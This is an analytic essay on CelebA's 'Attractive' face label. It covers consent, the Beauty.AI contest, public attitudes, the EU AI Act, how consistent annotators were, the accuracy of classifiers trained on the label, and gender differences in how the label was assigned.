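Researchers can do better than this. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) studied how four AI models rate attractiveness, using the Face Research Lab London Set. Everyone pictured in that set had signed a form allowing their image to be used in laboratory and web studies, in original or altered form. They may not have imagined an AI model scoring their looks, but they knew they were posing for research.

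The objection is weaker for celebrities, who are used to public comment on their appearance, than for the strangers whom a model rates after training on celebrities' pictures. Katzman and colleagues object to software that sorts people into social groups without their awareness or consent, because this denies them the chance to identify themselves. That argument is strongest for gender, where a person's own account has special authority. People have no such authority over whether others find them attractive, so the complaint about the "Attractive" label is closer to one about privacy or dignity.

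### The Beauty.AI contest

In 2016, the company Youth Laboratories ran Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest judged by software. People sent in selfies through an app. According to Tonya Riley in Inverse, five "robot judges" scored wrinkles, skin clarity and pigmentation, symmetry, resemblance to models of the same racial group, and the difference between a person's actual and apparent age.

Böhlen and colleagues describe the contest's 44 winners as mostly white and young. Riley reports that only one seemed to have darker skin and that the others were predominantly white or Asian. Accounts differ on the number of entrants. Böhlen and colleagues give it as "over 7'0000", presumably meaning 7,000. The Next Web's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016) reports more than 6,000 applicants from over 100 countries, and Riley says the judges scored more than 3,000 contestants.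 The last two figures could both be right if many applicants never reached the judges.

One dark-skinned winner out of 44 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of entrants had dark skin. If a tenth did, a selection that ignored skin colour would produce at most one such winner about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if a fifth did.

Alex Zhavoronkov, the contest's chief science officer, said that the winners surprised him. Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Talks Algorithm Bias* quotes his explanation that the data behind the software's standards of attractiveness included too few people from minorities. More varied data might well have produced more varied winners, but it would not have changed the criteria, two of which (few wrinkles and, presumably, looking young for one's age) reward youthful looks. The contest would still have presented the output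 of five scoring programs as a judgement of beauty.

The contest went offline after an outcry on social media, and its founders later relaunched it in a modified form as Diversity.AI. The entrants had submitted their own pictures, so consent was not the problem. The contest is only an analogy for CelebA, because there is no sign that its judges learned from CelebA's labels.

### Which inferences people accept

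For *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues surveyed 3,745 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose this marketplace partly because its workers have labelled some of the most important image datasets. About half of the participants read about a company that analysed social media portraits to choose advertisements, and the others read about one that analysed job applicants' photographs. Both groups rated whether each of eight inferences was acceptable (or a similar word), from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

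Participants mostly accepted software inferring skin colour for advertising (mean 2.88) but not for hiring (mean 4.19). They opposed inferring likability in both settings (5.04 and 5.16). Those who rejected judgements of character usually said that AI can't tell character from a face. The eight inferences did not include beauty, though Engelmann and colleagues expected people to use a distinct pattern of arguments about it.

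Members of the same team added it in a follow-up. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States, using the same two settings and the same scale. These are some of the mean ratings, where a higher number means more opposition:

| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.7 | 3.5 |
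| Emotional expression | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Skin colour | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Beautiful | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Trustworthy | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Intelligent | 5.1 | 4.9 |

People were more doubtful about beauty than about glasses or emotional expression, but less opposed to it than to judgements of character. Opinion on beauty was divided, both within countries and between them. The averages were close to 4, the neutral point, but the standard deviations were 1.9 and 2.0, and answers spread evenly over all seven options would have a standard deviation of 2.0.

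The most common argument about beauty was that it is subjective. One participant said the result would reflect only the programmers' view of beauty, and another warned of low self-esteem among people the software rated "not beautiful". A third thought the inference was justifiable for jobs that require physical attractiveness. Across all eight inferences, 53% of the arguments from Kenyan participants were favourable, compared with 31% of those from Japanese participants.

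These results don't show whether the public accepts or rejects beauty ratings by machines. They also concern a company that acts on its inferences. Ullstein and colleagues didn't ask whether researchers may keep such a label in a dataset.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some inferences from faces. Article 5(1)(g), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, covers systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by race, political, religious or philosophical views, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Attractiveness is not on the list. A system that estimates whether viewers would find a man attractive infers their reactions, not his sex life or orientation. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only where several conditions hold at once. The ban does not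 cover the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, an exception that the Act's *Recital 30* repeats. Adding an "Attractive" column to a lawfully acquired collection of photographs would therefore fall outside the ban even if attractiveness were on the list.

The list can produce odd results. One of Beauty.AI's judges compared entrants with models of their own racial group. If software inferred that group from the selfie, it might well break the law in Europe today, but the beauty score would not fall under this ban. The Act also prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but has no such rule for beauty. Yet participants in the four-country survey found software that reads emotional expressions in hiring more acceptable than software that judges beauty.

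A use that falls outside Article 5 can still be unlawful. An employer who screened applicants by attractiveness could face claims under discrimination or data protection law, particularly if the scores differed by sex or race.

### Reasons to keep the label

Auditors need a measure of attractiveness to test whether a system favours attractive people or makes some groups look more attractive than others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) scores faces with three models. One predicts CelebA's "Attractive" label, and the other two learned from graded ratings in the SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty datasets. The paper chose the SCUT model in advance as its main automated measure and reports each model's results separately.

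The three models' scores for the same images correlated at only 0.41 to 0.51, so any two of them shared about 17% to 26% of their variation. A difference that appears in all three is less likely to come from the taste of one group of raters. This safeguard is incomplete, because the SCUT raters and, reportedly, CelebA's annotators were in China. But this kind of audit depends only on the label predicting how some viewers react, which is a weaker assumption than that the label is true.

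The label is also evidence about the annotators who assigned it. Park and He used it to examine whether they held men and women to different standards, which they could not have done if the dataset's creators had deleted the column.

Psychologists also need recorded ratings. Engelmann and colleagues mention research linking first impressions of faces to hiring decisions, election results and jail sentences. To test whether good-looking defendants receive shorter sentences, researchers must first record which defendants people find good-looking. This justifies collecting ratings, though not necessarily CelebA's. A psychologist would do better to use consenting subjects and known raters, which would also answer most of the objections above.

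Deleting the label would not change the photographs. Park and He point out that CelebA's pictures of public figures reflect media conventions about who is visible and desirable. An image generator trained on them without any labels would still learn to produce polished celebrity faces. Labels such as "Young", "Heavy Makeup" and "Wearing Lipstick" would also remain, and existing copies of the dataset would still have all forty labels.

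Katzman and colleagues also write that removing labels can do harm, because a system without words for a group can erase it. They suggest that the right choice depends on the use, so a social media platform might drop tags that a tool for blind people should keep. These are weak reasons to keep "Attractive", because the label doesn't name a group, and a description for a blind user can mention a person's hair, clothes and expression instead.

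Removing the label would still help, because a researcher who trains a model on all forty attributes gets an attractiveness predictor even if they didn't want one. Moving the label to a separate file, under a name such as "annotators judged attractive", would prevent this and keep it available to auditors.

### Which uses survive

Hiring is the hardest use to defend. Applicants can be denied jobs because of the label, they have little real choice about taking part, and looks are irrelevant to most work. Looks do matter to a modelling agency, but it would need to know its clients' preferences rather than the annotators'. Public rankings such as Beauty.AI avoid the problem of consent but depend on presenting the score as an authoritative judgment.

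The case against using the label is weaker for an app that privately rates its user's own selfie, because the user has agreed and the developer could honestly describe the score as a prediction of what certain viewers would say. Critics could still reasonably worry that the scores will upset users or be lower for some groups than for others.

The objection applies least to audits, because they aim to expose a preference rather than act on it, and auditors can report whose ratings they used. Psychological research is defensible under the same conditions, preferably with photographs from outside CelebA.

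Most of the objections barely apply when researchers use the label as a fairness benchmark and keep the model in the laboratory, because nobody receives a rating of their face. The celebrities' lack of consent is still a problem, but it is equally a problem for benchmarks that use their smiles or eyeglasses. Researchers have little need for this particular label, since those less contested attributes can serve much of the same purpose. Publishing the trained model also lets anyone use it to rate strangers. Researchers can avoid that by keeping the model private, although anyone with CelebA's public files can train another.

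## How consistent the label is

The main evidence on how often two people would give the same face the same "Attractive" label comes from two experiments by Wu and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict. Two people who labelled the same CelebA images disagreed about attractiveness on 37.7% of them. But CelebA's own "Attractive" labels conflict for only 9.5% of the pictures that appear twice in the dataset.

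### Two annotators and a thousand faces

For the first experiment, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from CelebA and had two annotators label each one for all forty attributes. The annotators worked separately and saw only the cropped face. They disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about "Attractive" on 377, the sixth-highest count of the forty. They disagreed about high cheekbones on 512, slightly more than the 500 or so expected if both had chosen by coin toss.

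Agreement on 62% of faces is about what the research on taste predicts. The ratings given by the women in Vienna, for example, imply that two of them would have agreed on about 65%. If each of the two annotators said yes to half the faces, they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement would then be 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

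Wu and colleagues don't report how often each annotator said yes, so some of the disagreement may come from one annotator being stricter than the other rather than from different tastes. Two annotators are also a very small sample, and another pair could easily have agreed on 55% or 70%.

Other researchers use these figures to classify or choose attributes, sometimes inaccurately. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) uses them to check its division of CelebA's attributes into subjective and non-subjective ones, with 85% agreement as the threshold. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) picks "Smiling", "Male" and "Young" on the grounds that each was over 95% consistent in manual labelling. Only "Male" was that consistent; the two annotators agreed on 86% of images for "Smiling" and 83% for "Young".

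### Duplicate photographs

The second experiment compared CelebA's existing labels on copies of the same picture. Celebrity photographs circulate widely online, so the dataset contains copies with different brightness or editing. Wu and colleagues used face-recognition software to find very similar pairs among each celebrity's pictures, then inspected the pairs and discarded those in which the face differed, such as pairs with the mouth closed in one picture and open in the other. This left 5,068 pairs showing 3,094 celebrities. The two "Attractive" labels conflicted in 482 pairs, the third-highest count after pointy nose and oval face.

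A raw count makes rare attributes look consistent, because two labels that are nearly always "no" will nearly always match. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the number of conflicts by the number expected if the labels were random but had the same base rate. If $p$ is the share of images with the label, $N$ the number of pairs and $N_{\text{differ}}$ the number of conflicts, their inconsistency score is

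$$\frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)\,N}$$

A score of 0 means perfect consistency, and 1 means that the labels conflict as often as random labels would. Of the 10,136 images in the pairs, 5,650 carry the "Attractive" label, so $p$ is 0.557. Random labels would conflict in 2 × 0.557 × 0.443 = 49.3% of the pairs, or 2,501 pairs. Dividing the 482 observed conflicts by 2,501 gives 0.193, the published score. Subtracting that from 1 gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81.

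The paper mistakenly describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree. Dividing by that number would give 0.002 for eyeglasses, but the published value is 0.022. The mistake is harder to notice for "Attractive", where the same calculation gives 0.188, which is close to the published value.

| Attribute | Two annotators disagree | CelebA's labels for duplicates conflict | Inconsistency score for duplicates |
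|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% | 0.136 |
| "Attractive" | 37.7% | 9.5% | 0.193 |
| "Young" | 16.9% | 3.7% | 0.097 |
| "Smiling" | 14.1% | 3.9% | 0.077 |
| Earrings | 5.0% | 6.6% | 0.204 |
| "Male" | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.070 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.022 |

By this score, 16 attributes are less consistent than "Attractive". The labels for earrings are slightly less consistent than those for "Attractive", even though two people looking at cropped faces agreed about earrings 95% of the time.

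### Why the two rates differ

The first rate measures agreement between two new annotators, and the second measures agreement among CelebA's own labels. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each annotator matched CelebA's "Attractive" labels for the thousand images, which would have connected the two rates.

The cause of the gap probably isn't specific to attractiveness, because the gap for high cheekbones is even larger. *Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition* (Lingenfelter, 2021), a master's thesis that audits CelebA's labels at length, gives a likely reason for the cheekbone gap. Of the images labelled as having high cheekbones, 85.6% are also labelled as smiling. CelebA's annotators seem to have shared a rule of thumb, perhaps unknowingly, that raised cheeks count as high cheekbones. The two later annotators apparently had no such rule.

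CelebA's annotators might have had a similar understanding of "Attractive", but similar backgrounds alone can't plausibly explain a conflict rate of only 9.5%. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* describes 50 annotators, all young adults recruited in mainland China. If a different annotator labelled each copy, their underlying scores would have had to correlate at about 0.96 (assuming a bell curve and an even split between yes and no). The usual figure for two people from one culture is 0.47, so shared taste almost certainly couldn't produce that much agreement. The annotators may also have worked from the same instructions or example pictures, and an explicit rule, such as saying yes to young women in make-up, could produce a correlation of 0.96.

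Several votes per image would also reduce conflicts. But under the same assumptions, if CelebA's annotators disagreed as much as the later pair did, the company would have needed a majority vote of more than 50 people on each copy, which is more than the whole reported workforce. Three or five votes would have helped, but they can't account for most of the gap on their own.

The simplest explanation is that a single annotator labelled all the pictures of any given celebrity. Wu and colleagues looked for duplicates only among pictures of the same person, so the same annotator would have labelled both copies, perhaps within minutes. The 9.5% would measure how often annotators contradicted themselves. The women in Vienna would have changed an estimated 20% of yes-or-no answers after a week, so about half that rate is believable over a much shorter interval.

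The labels vary between pictures of the same person, so they can't come from an annotator who decided once for each celebrity. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, measured this variation with an index that runs from 0, when all of a person's pictures have the same label, to 100, when they are evenly split. "Attractive" scored 31.8, compared with 1.3 for "Male" and 52.8 for "Smiling". A score of 31.8 means that about 16% of a typical celebrity's pictures have the less common label for that person. Lingenfelter reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51 between pictures of the same person. Assuming an even split of labels overall, two different pictures of one celebrity would have conflicting labels about 24% of the time. CelebA's labels for different photographs of a person therefore match more often than two new annotators' labels for the same photograph.

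One annotator per celebrity can't be the whole explanation either, because classifiers match 81% of the labels on celebrities they have never seen. At best, a classifier gives the more likely answer for each image. If it is right 81% of the time, the less likely answer comes up at most 19% of the time on average, and two independent rounds of CelebA's labelling would differ on at most 2 × 0.19 × 0.81, or 31%, of images, compared with 37.7% for the later pair. CelebA's labelling was therefore somewhat more consistent than the later pair, whether through shared rules, similar annotators or multiple votes, although the duplicates probably make it look more consistent than it was.

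Cropping probably matters less. If CelebA's annotators saw the full photographs, the extra information might have made their answers more consistent. But the full versions of two duplicates can differ more than the faces do, which would make their labels conflict more often. Cropping also can't explain the gap for high cheekbones, since a crop still shows the cheeks.

The choice of images may contribute too. A photograph that appears on several websites is probably popular, and popular portraits may be easier to judge than randomly chosen ones. The "Attractive" label is slightly more common among the duplicates (55.7%) than in CelebA as a whole (51.3%).

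### Tests that would separate the explanations

The company's assignment records would settle most of this at once. Without them, researchers could still learn a good deal from the public files and some new labels:

- Duplicates filed under different people. CelebA has some errors in its identity groups, so copies of one photograph may sit under two names. If the company gave each celebrity to one annotator, these copies would mostly have gone to different annotators. A conflict rate of 25% or 30% among them, instead of 9.5%, would be strong evidence for this arrangement. Finding enough such pairs might be difficult.
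- Repeated labels from one person. The researchers could mix duplicates into a long series of images and see how often each annotator contradicts themselves. A rate near 10% would fit the single-annotator explanation, and a rate near 20% would count against it.
- A new panel resembling the old one. If young adults in mainland China, working separately and without a detailed rule, disagreed on only 15% of faces, similar backgrounds would explain far more than the psychological studies suggest. Showing half of them crops and the other half full photographs would measure the effect of cropping in the same experiment.
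- Votes recorded one by one. The panel's individual answers would show how quickly conflicts fall as the number of votes per image rises, and so how many votes CelebA's figures would require.

### From disagreement to error

One can turn a rate of disagreement into a rate of error, given some strong assumptions. Suppose that every face has a correct answer, that each label is wrong with probability $e$ whether the correct answer is yes or no, and that errors on two labels are independent. Two labels then conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, so the conflict rate $d$ and the error rate are related by

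$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

The two annotators' disagreement rate of 37.7% implies an error rate of about 25%, and the duplicates' disagreement rate of 9.5% implies about 5%. The annotators disagreed about high cheekbones more than half the time, which no error rate can produce under these assumptions.

The 5% estimates the share of "Attractive" labels that are wrong only if errors are independent, and CelebA's errors often are not. The best evidence comes from "Mouth Slightly Open", an attribute that people can check. Wu and colleagues found that 20.9% of its "no" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6% of its "yes" labels (their abstract swaps the two figures). Lingenfelter separately checked 400 "no" labels and found 21.5% wrong. If such errors were independent, about 19% of the duplicate pairs, or nearly 1,000, would have conflicting labels for this attribute. Only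 178 do, so when one copy has the wrong label, the other usually does too.

The assumption that there is a correct answer is even harder to defend for attractiveness. If three-quarters of viewers would say yes to some faces and three-quarters would say no to the rest, two viewers chosen at random would disagree 37.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate for the two annotators, and the formula would again give an error rate of 25%, even though every viewer had reported their own taste accurately. The 25% is the share of viewers in the minority, and it counts as error only if the label is meant to record the majority's view.

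### How often other people agree with CelebA

Two groups of researchers have compared people's answers directly with CelebA's. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three evaluators check each attribute on 50 randomly chosen images labelled as having it and 50 labelled as not having it. The evaluators agreed with CelebA 81% of the time on "Attractive", compared with 100% on "Male", 75% on "Young" and 85% across all forty attributes.

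According to counts reconstructed from the other published figures, the evaluators agreed with 37 of the 50 "yes" labels and 44 of the 50 "no" labels, so they were a little stricter than CelebA's annotators. With only 100 images, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 73% to 89%.

It is unclear how much using three evaluators improved on using one. Terhörst and colleagues report a little over 16,000 new labels for the three datasets they checked, which together have about 160 attributes. At 100 images per attribute, that is one answer per image, so the three may have divided the work or combined their answers. The researchers also don't mention whether the evaluators could see the existing labels, which would have encouraged agreement. The same evaluators agreed with all 100 "Attractive" labels they checked in the team's own dataset. A model had assigned those labels and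 left out the faces it was unsure about, but perfect agreement on a matter of taste is still surprising. Terhörst and colleagues caution that the results reflect the evaluators' subjective opinions.

The second comparison comes from *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, in which Lu and Zhong (2024) tested LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it one yes-or-no question for each attribute on 1,000 CelebA images. Its answers matched the dataset's labels 79.5% of the time across all forty attributes, but on "Attractive" they matched only 591 of the 1,000 labels. A model that answered at random would have matched about 500, however often it said yes, because about half of CelebA's images carry the label.

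Two reviewers then relabelled the 409 disputed images. Their labels matched CelebA's on 298 and the model's on 111. On "Smiling", they matched the model's in 87 of 119 disputes, so the reviewers were not simply deferring to the dataset. Their judgments of attractiveness were evidently closer to the annotators' than to the model's predictions.

Lu and Zhong take a majority vote among CelebA's "Attractive" label, the model's prediction and the reviewers' answers, and find the label correct for 889 of the 1,000 images. This overstates the label's reliability, because nobody rechecked the 591 images on which the model and CelebA agreed, and the vote counts all of them as correct. The reviewers rejected CelebA's label on 27% of the images where the model and CelebA disagreed. They would probably have rejected it less often on the others, so a full check might have found a rejection rate somewhat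 below 27%.

Newcomers therefore seem to disagree with CelebA on roughly a fifth to a quarter of faces, less often than the two annotators disagreed with each other. One would expect this if the label is closer to a consensus than a single person's answer usually is. The comparison is loose, though, because it involves different people and different images.

### Newer models

LLaVA-NeXT's result is now mainly of historical interest. Lu and Zhong tested a version with 8 billion parameters that ran on a single graphics card, and models have improved a lot since 2024. Nobody appears to have published the same test of CelebA's "Attractive" label with a current model, but related work suggests what the result might be.

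In the closest study, a 2026 experiment, Grandas and colleagues compared Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with 2,513 people on 102 faces from outside CelebA. The models ranked the faces in nearly the same order as the average human ratings, matching that order at least as closely as individual people did. But their scores were consistently too high and fell in a narrow range. A model like this could rank CelebA's faces well, yet its yes-or-no answers could still differ from many of CelebA's labels because it would label too many faces attractive. Researchers would do better to ask for a score and choose the cut-off themselves.

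Models may have this tendency with other attributes too. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, found that open models reported privacy-related attributes as present more often than human annotators did. Some of the extra answers were correct, because the annotators had missed things in the pictures. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, likewise reports that annotators accepted or used a model's suggestions in about half of the difficult cases in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects.

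In both studies, a person could look again and see that the model was right, but if a current model disagreed with CelebA about whether a face is attractive, a second look would only add another opinion. Models can give such opinions cheaply. Lu and Zhong estimated that a model could produce all forty labels for 1,000 images for about $4, compared with at least $530 for human annotators.

### Why "Mouth Slightly Open" could be corrected

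Wu and colleagues also produced a corrected set of labels, but only for "Mouth Slightly Open". They had searched for errors only in the twelve attributes on which two people could agree at least 95% of the time. They chose this one because it was fairly evenly split, had a lopsided error rate and was easy to label consistently.

The researchers defined a mouth as open if the lips aren't touching or if there is a straw, glass or cigarette between them. They added a third answer for pictures in which something such as a microphone hides the mouth. They then corrected CelebA's test images by hand and trained several classifiers on different parts of the corrected set. The researchers checked only a sample of the new images on which the classifiers agreed, and people labelled the others or left them for another round. The researchers corrected 60,858 images by hand, and the share of open mouths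 rose from 48% to 63%.

Classifiers trained and tested on the original labels were about 94% accurate, which gave no sign that a fifth of the "no" labels were wrong. When tested on the corrected labels, classifiers trained on the original labels were only 85% to 86% accurate, while those trained on corrected labels were 95% accurate.

Nearly every step of this procedure fails for "Attractive". No visible criterion, such as whether the lips touch, can settle a dispute, so two annotators who reconsidered a face could agree only if one of them gave way. The procedure was supposed to continue until a new annotator would agree with at least 95% of the labels, but the two annotators agreed on 62%. Agreement among classifiers would show that a face resembles others with the label, not that the label is correct. A "corrected" column would mostly replace the taste of CelebA's annotators with that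 of the correctors.

Automatic methods have the same difficulty. In *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, Speth and Hand built software to search CelebA for mislabelled images. An unexpected label for eyeglasses is probably a mistake, but one for "Attractive" could just as well reflect an annotator's unusual taste. Replacing each label with the majority label for that celebrity wouldn't work either, since a person can look better in one picture than in another. Liu and Guo wanted a single answer per person for most attributes, but they treat attractiveness as depending on the picture.

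Researchers can also find errors by looking for labels that contradict each other. Lingenfelter found that 6.8% of CelebA's images have labels that can't both be true, such as straight hair and wavy hair. *LogicNet* (2023) cleaned attributes with strong logical links, including those for facial hair and baldness, and put ambiguous attributes in a separate category. This method can't find wrong "Attractive" labels, because no combination of the other 39 labels rules "Attractive" in or out.

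*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method for training on biased labels and tests it against the corrected labels for "Mouth Slightly Open". "Attractive" has no corrected labels, so researchers could not check whether such a method had removed the annotators' bias from it.

Some cleaning is still possible. Anyone training on "Attractive" could drop the 166 images that Wu and colleagues found unusable for labelling faces. They could also remove both copies in each of the 482 conflicting pairs, which contain at least some careless answers, rather than choosing between them. That would remove fewer than 1,000 of the 202,599 images. *RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, instead leaves "Attractive" out as subjective and ambiguous, along with eleven of CelebA's other attributes.

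## What classifiers trained on the label learn

Since 2014, networks trained on CelebA have matched the "Attractive" label on about 81% of new faces. A network could do this by learning something close to beauty or by learning which people are young, female and wearing make-up, so accuracy alone can't show which it learned.

### Accuracy

In 2017, Böhlen and colleagues trained a small neural network on CelebA, shrinking each image to 32 by 32 pixels. It matched the "Attractive" label 50.0% of the time after training on 5,000 images and 51.2% after training on 25,000. Doubling the width of the images raised the match rate to 51.5%. About 51% of CelebA's images carry the label, so the network did no better than a model that always predicts "Attractive".

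Böhlen and colleagues treat "Attractive" as a special case, because the same network scored above 90% on 12 of the 40 attributes. Those scores are less impressive than they look. Very few of the celebrities are bald, for example, so always answering "not bald" is right about 98% of the time. The last column below shows the score for always giving the more common answer, calculated from the precision and recall figures in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*:

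| Attribute | Small network | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Pale skin | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Chubby | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Goatee | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| Eyeglasses | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Rosy cheeks | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| "Attractive" | 51.5% | 52.0% |

The network therefore seems to have learned hardly anything about these other attributes either. "Attractive" stood out because its labels are evenly split, so always guessing the more common label would not produce high accuracy.

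Böhlen and colleagues' second network was much larger and had been pretrained on more than a million everyday photographs. They kept its visual features and trained only a new classifier on top. Its accuracy on "Attractive" was 74.7% with 1,500 training images and 76.3% with 15,000. It scored lower than the small network on chubbiness (83.7%) and goatees (89.3%). They take this as a sign that a network's design matters more for some attributes than for others. More likely, the second experiment used a more even mix of images with and without each attribute, since always answering "no" would beat both scores on an ordinary sample.

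Later networks score about five points higher. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) reports 82.6%. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.3% and 81.3% for two networks of quite different designs. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), a fine-tuned version of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, reached 81%. Differences of a point or two mean little because the papers used different test images, but scores have improved only slightly over twelve years of progress in computer vision.

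Models need training on the label to reach this accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.2-Vision, an open model that answers questions about pictures, without training it on the label, its answers matched fewer than 70% of the "Attractive" labels.

### How accurate a perfect model could be

Some of the remaining 19% may be impossible to predict. The disagreement rate measured for the later annotators implies an error rate of about 25%, and the one for CelebA's duplicate photographs implies about 5%. Even a perfect model would be limited to about 75% accuracy by the first estimate, or 95% by the second. Both estimates assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

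Some faces are surely harder to judge than others, which lowers both ceilings. In the extreme case, where annotators always agree about the easy faces and toss a coin for the rest, the ceilings would drop to 62% and 90%.

Networks have passed the first ceiling but are still well short of the second. They may be missing something visible in the pictures. Alternatively, the same annotator may have labelled both copies of most duplicates, in which case that person's personal taste would make the labels agree without helping a model predict labels for new celebrities.

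The long plateau is weak evidence for the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues' two networks matched more than 98% of the "Male" labels and more than 99% of the eyeglasses labels, so they had no general difficulty with faces, but all the networks could still be missing the same information in the images.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the score that a network computes for each face before converting it into a probability. A score above zero means yes. Few faces score near zero for "Male", but many do for "Attractive". If every face's score rose by a small amount $\delta$, the share of positive answers would rise by roughly $\delta$ times the density of scores at zero. A slight change in lighting or pose can therefore change many answers about "Attractive" and hardly any about "Male".

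### Which labels go together

Park and He set out to find what lies behind the label in an audit they published in May 2026. They began with CelebA's labels, before training any classifier. For each pair of the 39 other attributes, they calculated the correlation $r$ across all 202,599 images and converted it into a distance:

$$d = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

Attributes that always occur together are at distance 0, and unrelated ones are at 0.5. Park and He then repeatedly merged the attributes or groups with the smallest average distance between them. They stopped at seven clusters, and having more than seven gained little.

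Two clusters contain 30 of the 39 attributes. One has 16, including "Young", heavy make-up, lipstick, earrings, wavy hair, smiling and high cheekbones. The other has 14, including "Male", grey hair, baldness, chubbiness, double chin, eyeglasses, neckties and several kinds of facial hair. Lipstick and heavy make-up are the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.80. Some other attributes in the same cluster, such as "Young" and "Smiling", are barely correlated.

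Park and He then assigned each image to the cluster whose attributes it had the largest share of. A face with 8 of the 16 youthful and cosmetic attributes and 3 of the 14 ageing and masculine ones has shares of 0.50 and 0.21, so it goes to the youthful and cosmetic cluster. In a small cluster, one attribute can be enough for a large share. "Wearing Hat" is a cluster by itself, so anyone in a hat has a share of 1 and will usually be assigned to it, whatever the rest of the face looks like.

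The rule also makes it very hard for a woman to be placed in the ageing and masculine cluster, because 5 of its 14 attributes are "Male" and four kinds of facial hair. Having no beard counts towards the youthful cluster.

### How the label differs between women and men

Next, Park and He fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that an image carries the "Attractive" label. If $p$ is the probability of the label, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. For an image in cluster $k$, with $M=1$ if the face is labelled male and 0 if it is labelled female, the model is

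$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_k + \gamma M + \delta_k M$$

The youthful and cosmetic cluster is the baseline, with $\beta_k$ and $\delta_k$ both zero. For women in that cluster, the log odds are $\beta_0 = 1.081$, which gives a probability of 0.747. For men, adding $\gamma = -2.008$ lowers the log odds to $-0.927$, which gives a probability of 0.284.

Moving to the ageing and masculine cluster adds $-3.854$ for women, which takes the probability down to 0.059. For men, $\delta_k = 2.571$ offsets much of that fall, and the probability is 0.099. The published coefficients give the following rates for all seven clusters:

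| Cluster | Female faces labelled "Attractive" | Male faces labelled "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, cosmetics and smiling | 75% | 28% |
| Brown hair, bangs | 60% | 40% |
| Pale skin | 78% | 50% |
| Narrow eyes, blurry picture | 27% | 10% |
| Black hair, straight hair, bushy eyebrows | 64% | 39% |
| Ageing, weight and facial hair | 6% | 10% |
| Hat | 35% | 14% |

These rates come from CelebA's own labels, not from a trained classifier. The regression has 14 coefficients for 14 groups, so it exactly reproduces the share of images labeled "Attractive" in each group.

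Women receive the label more often than men in every cluster but one. Between the two large clusters, the odds of receiving it fall by a factor of 47 for women and about 3.6 for men. Park and He consider this difference consistent with a narrower standard of attractiveness for women.

The difference between the sexes depends partly on how one measures the fall. Park and He compare log odds, and on that scale they also find a larger penalty for women in the cluster for hats and in the cluster for narrow eyes and blurry pictures. In proportional terms, women and men in these clusters lose about the same. For example, women with narrow eyes or in blurry pictures receive the label 36% as often as women in the youthful cluster, and the figure for men is 35%. Of the three clusters in which both sexes do worse than in the baseline, only the ageing and masculine one reduces women's chances of receiving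 the label clearly more than men's on every scale.

The size of the asymmetry between women and men also depends on the baseline. The youthful and cosmetic cluster is close to the best one for women but only fourth of seven for men. If the baseline were the cluster of black hair, straight hair and bushy eyebrows, the asymmetry would still be clear, but the fall in odds would be about 5 times as large for women as for men, instead of 13 times.

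Its weakest point is the small number of women in the ageing and masculine cluster. The coefficient for female faces there has a standard error of 0.390, which implies about 119 women, 7 of whom carry the label. Their true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 12%, so the apparent reversal, in which 10% of men but only 6% of women carry the label, may be chance. The fall from 75% can't be chance, since even 12% is far lower. But these women are unusual, and some may be men whom the annotators labelled female by mistake.

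The shortage of women also makes two terms in the regression strongly collinear. Nearly everyone in this cluster is male, so the term for belonging to the cluster carries almost the same information as the term for being a male face in it. The variance inflation factor, the usual measure of collinearity, is 136 and 138 for these two terms and below 7 for all the others. The regression reproduces each group's share exactly, so collinearity doesn't distort the 6% or the 10%, but it makes the comparison between them imprecise.

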